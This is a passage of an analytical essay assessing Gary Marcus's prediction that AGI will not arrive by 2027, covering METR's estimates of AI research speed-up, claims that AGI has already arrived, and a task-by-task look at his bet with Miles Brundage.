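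The published numbers are less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, in which case some of the acceleration was just catching up. If 1.4 is the better number and AI still causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3.

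Public models alone understate the pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models fit a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate, but the newer unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted that analysis.

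Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match a speed-up of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. Most of these inputs come from one company and several could be wrong for the same reason, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

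Timing is also tight. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected the path from automated coding to superintelligence to take about a year, and Lifland expected about two. If SAR arrived in September 2027, AI would have four months to go from excelling at AI research to excelling at virtually everything. Marcus could therefore be wrong about the feedback loop and still be right that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. This is presumably part of why the authors are more confident about SAR than about TED-AI.

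### Research taste

The doubling concerns tasks with clear criteria for success. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". People still supplied most of the judgement, which AI would have to supply on the path to SAR.

METR tested this more directly in an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for public models. METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse at tasks that needed judgement. In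 one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

These results fit poorly with the November forecast. In the median case of Lifland and colleagues' restricted model, AI already matches a median researcher's research taste by September 2026. A median researcher at METR would presumably think of a useful evaluation occasionally. The grading result also matters, because the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on models judging subjective work well enough for their judgments to be used in training.

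Neither result is decisive. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at it. Judgement could also improve quickly once companies find a way to train it. But the two results are the best public evidence on the step Marcus doubted in 2025, and so far they favour him.

### Forecasts with less behind them

Other people have named similar dates without showing a model. Musk made his August 2026 forecast after his 2024 prediction of AGI in 2025 had failed, and that failure is a reason to give the new forecast little weight. Marcus has offered him million-dollar bets. Musk has not answered, but his silence is not evidence about AI.

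Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but that statement doesn't predict when it will get there. *AI 2027* cites him and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as predicting AGI within five years. A five-year prediction made in 2025 could be correct even if AGI didn't arrive until 2030. The State of AI Report has used the phrase "AGI 2027", but without a definition or a model, it is hard to know what would make that prediction wrong.

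Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2047.

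The difference in definitions probably explains only a little of the gap between 2050 and 2027. The panel's milestone is broader than TED-AI because it covers every such occupation, so a single difficult one would delay it. But AI only has to beat the 90th percentile in each occupation to reach the panel's milestone, while a TED-AI has to beat the top experts. A TED-AI would already meet most of the panel's standard. If it could also do AI research better than any person, the last few occupations seem unlikely to take another two decades.

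Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and some of it from when the institute asked. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's study and the autumn's mathematical results. At that time, Lifland's own median forecast for Automated Coder, the easiest of the three milestones, was still mid-2030.

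## Where the prediction stands in December 2026

Marcus's forecast for 2026 has only weeks left, and by his own definitions it will almost certainly come true. Nobody has shown that a single system passes three of his five tests from 2022, or that any system scores 100% under the 2025 definition. But some prominent people think AGI has already arrived.

### Claims that AGI is already here

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reprints the whole post. Huang mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia systems that trained the model, but he didn't define AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the start of the "AGI era".

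Huang's post is very weak evidence. He sells AI chips, and he had already announced AGI in March, citing AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On an earnings call in August, he dismissed the milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which doesn't meet the "general" part of the term.

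*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made a much more careful case in *Nature* in February. Marcus and two colleagues answered it in their essay on the "rumors" of AGI. The article starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ..." (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Chen and colleagues don't require perfection, since no person is perfect. They don't require independent goals either, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question.

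Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the evidence they accept for general intelligence. They look for ordinary conversation first, then for expert work such as gold-medal scores in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They judged that the best LLMs had already shown both. They also describe a superhuman level, marked by revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but don't require it for general intelligence because few people would qualify.

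But expert results in many fields don't show that a system can do almost all cognitive tasks. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the 2025 definition, while nearly every adult can remember what they learned yesterday. Chen and colleagues make a good case that AGI doesn't have to be flawless, but GPT-5 lacked this ability altogether rather than making occasional mistakes with it.

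They also argue that hallucination shouldn't disqualify LLMs, because people have false memories and assert them confidently. In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. This is a better argument than pointing out models' mistakes, because a person who knows when they might be wrong can stop and check. But the experiment covers only one kind of task, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

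The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection on Daily Nous, that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. This is a serious problem for inferring intelligence from behaviour, but it matters less for Marcus's forecast because both definitions he has endorsed are tests of what a system can do.

Chen and colleagues can't show that Marcus misjudged how fast AI would improve, because they wrote in or before February 2026 about models that largely existed when he made the forecast. If they are right, AGI was already here in December 2025 and his forecast was wrong from the start. The disagreement is about what "AGI" means, and their evidence isn't enough to show AGI under the stricter definition Marcus has used since 2022.

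### The restatement in Dubai

Marcus repeated at the GITEX technology summit in Dubai that we won't reach AGI in 2027. Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a Turkish report dated 7 December 2026, quotes him as calling this his number one prediction. He told the audience that current systems still lack reliability and deep understanding.

In an interview at the summit for Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام فرصة لإعادة ضبط بوصلة الاستثمارات* (2026), he said that current AI can do parts of people's work but isn't advanced enough to replace them in whole jobs, and he doubted that it would eliminate large numbers of jobs in the next few years. As a warning, he cited Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI could replace radiologists within five years. The failure of that forecast is a good reason to distrust confident dates for automation, but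 it is weak evidence about what the models of 2026 can do. Legal and practical obstacles can also slow companies in replacing workers, so AGI could arrive some time before whole jobs disappear.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

The most concrete test of the forecast is the bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

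Four of the tasks come from the list Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022. Marcus and Brundage left out the fifth item on that list, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robotics.

Judges whom both men must approve will decide the bet. They have broad discretion and may take months. They are supposed to assess whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, which the bet puts at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a product for it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

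If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage breaks even on average when his probability of winning, *p*, satisfies 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%.

That calculation probably overstates how confident Brundage had to be. Both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. The 91% figure still holds if Brundage would have given his $20,000 to charity anyway and sees no value in Marcus's choice of charity. If he thinks Marcus would choose a fairly good one, he loses much less by being wrong.

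The odds are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes. He added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from them, and he was right, because accepting the bet on those terms only required him to think he had more than a 9% chance of winning.

Brundage's side of the bet is also harder to win than "eight out of ten" sounds, because three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI does the other seven, it must do at least one of these for him to win. If AI were certain to do the seven, and its chances on the other three were equal and independent, it would need about a 55% chance on each to give him a 91% chance of winning.

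Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. Only 54 people took part. Their forecasts are undated, so the figures may not reflect the mathematical results of 2026. It is unclear whether Brundage is still as confident as he was in 2024.

### The ten tasks

The marks in this table are provisional, since only the judges can settle the bet. "Arguable" means a reasonable judge could go either way. "Untested" means the evidence is too indirect to support a verdict.

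| Task | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Untested | Needs vision, sound and memory together |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Arguable | Strong reading scores, but reliability over a whole book is uncertain |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything | Untested | One invented fact can spoil a piece |
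| Master almost any new video game within hours | Untested | Skill at familiar games isn't enough |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Arguable | Software can check citations but not arguments |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguable | Agents can write large programs, but not reliably without bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Unmet | Success with some literary texts doesn't extend to whole books |
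| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Unmet | Same problem of sustained quality |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Arguable | Depends on how judges treat mathematics and human guidance |
| Turn published proofs into checkable form | Arguable | AI can do it often, but the test requires 20 out of 20 |

**Films and novels.** Novels are easier for AI systems than films. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing under the 2025 definition but did much worse on vision and hearing. To understand a film, a system must also connect an early detail with a plot twist two hours later and recognize what is funny. Newer models may well be able to do this, but GPT-5's scores are not evidence that they can.

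**Biographies and briefs.** Both tasks depend on avoiding hallucinations. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in The New York Times for length and quality. If an obituary contains 100 facts and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about one obituary in ten would contain an error (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%). But the bet allows $1 million of computing, which would pay for extensive checking against sources.

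Legal citations are easier to check than the facts of someone's life, because a program can look up every case in a database. Courts have caught many lawyers filing briefs with cases that a chatbot invented, but that mostly shows what happens when nobody checks, not that a careful system is infeasible. It is harder to measure whether a real case supports the argument and whether the brief would persuade a judge.

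**Video games.** The bet requires a system to learn "almost any" new game and solve original puzzles in it, so practice on famous games helps little. Without special help, models at the start of 2026 still seemed unable to play even Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Newer models may be much better.

**Code.** Reliability is now a bigger obstacle than length. By early 2026, AI agents had written programs as big as a web browser and a C compiler, although not perfectly. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was tested on 19 programming tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. It completed 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Models have improved since February, but the bet asks for bug-free code, a standard that few human programmers meet at 10,000 lines. Lean could check the code of the Riemann proof against a formal statement, but a non-expert's description of an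 app is far less precise.

**Formalising proofs.** The original task was to translate "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage made it easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The system must now formalise all of the 20 papers it is given, which come from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that can be connected to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading.

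OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how hard it is to get 20 out of 20. About 13% of its machine-checked files didn't state the theorem in the accompanying paper. A system with the same failure rate on each paper would have about a 6% chance of getting all 20 right (0.87²⁰). To have an even chance, it would need to succeed on about 96.6% of papers. But OpenAI was formalising hundreds of new results in bulk, while the bet allows a large budget for just 20. A second model could also compare each formal statement with the paper and catch many of the mismatches. Formalisation is probably the task closest to being met.

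**Books and screenplays.** There is some evidence of literary skill in short pieces. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* mentions that readers preferred some LLM-generated literary texts to those of human experts. But longer creative work still looks weak, and a book has to stay good for hundreds of pages. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of predictions for the year, includes a test in which AI has to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*. The forecaster asked two leading models, and both answered that AI had clearly not done this yet. This is only a hint, since the test involves a game and models are questionable judges of fiction, but it suggests that the difficulty is sustaining quality and not just producing enough text.

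### Do the proofs count as Nobel-calibre discoveries?

This task could decide the bet, because it is the only one of the three hardest on which Brundage already has a serious claim. It requires AI to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement.

"Nobel-caliber" describes a level of achievement, so a proof could qualify even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would be a candidate for any prize in the field. Marcus could argue that a proof isn't a scientific discovery, but that would be a rather technical objection.

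Human involvement is a bigger problem for the Riemann proof, because Levent Alpöge guided the early work. Willison (2026) noted in August that Terence Tao has predicted a future of "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The Riemann proof partly fits that description, although Claude also made creative contributions.

Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem is a better candidate on this point, because Anthropic credited the model with the argument. But it is less clearly paradigm-shifting, because a counterexample can settle a famous question without giving mathematicians a new way to work on others. The Riemann proof may contain such a method, but mathematicians can't yet follow the whole argument well enough to use it.

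Neither result meets every part of the wording, because the one with the stronger claim to importance had more human guidance. The judges could still accept the task as met, since the bet is about what is feasible, and the two results make it quite plausible that a model could soon produce something as important as the Riemann proof without human guidance. A confirmed discovery in physics or biology would remove the doubt about whether mathematics counts, but the November physics results are still only candidates.

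Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that LLMs had begun solving long-open problems with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, far below the bet's $1 million limit. That figure refers to OpenAI's August results, and the Riemann proof may have cost much more.

Verdicts on AI mathematics have also gone out of date quickly. In January 2026, Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) still described them as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Riemann proof came three months later. The remaining doubts about this task could also become outdated in the more than one year left.

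### "Approximately zero"

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". On a strict reading he was right, because even in December none of the ten clearly counts as met. His estimate also fits his earlier forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if the number were zero.

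But "solved" is a stricter standard than the one he agreed to with Brundage. The judges have to ask what AI could do with a reasonable budget, and people often find that out late. In August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten of the open mathematics problems it was tried on. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* points out that when other models were then tried on the same problems, they turned out to be more capable than people had realised. An ability can exist for months before anyone looks for it, so a count of public successes tends to be too low.

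Marcus also gave no verdict on the individual tasks. He mentioned Pulitzer-worthy novels and the tendency to make things up, two of his best examples. The novel-reading and proof-formalising tasks were much less favourable to him even then, and the discovery task became harder to dismiss in November. "Approximately zero" was a fair count if it included only certain successes, but the judges might accept more tasks than that.

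Marcus is still better placed to win the bet. If the book and screenplay tasks remain out of reach, Brundage needs all eight of the others, including three for which there is too little evidence to judge. If each of those eight had a 90% chance by the end of 2027 and the chances were independent, he would have only a 43% chance of getting them all. They aren't independent, because a model that stopped inventing facts would do better at obituaries, legal briefs and questions about novels. His chance would therefore be higher than 43% if each task were 90% likely, but 90% is generous for tasks as different as learning an unfamiliar video game and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.
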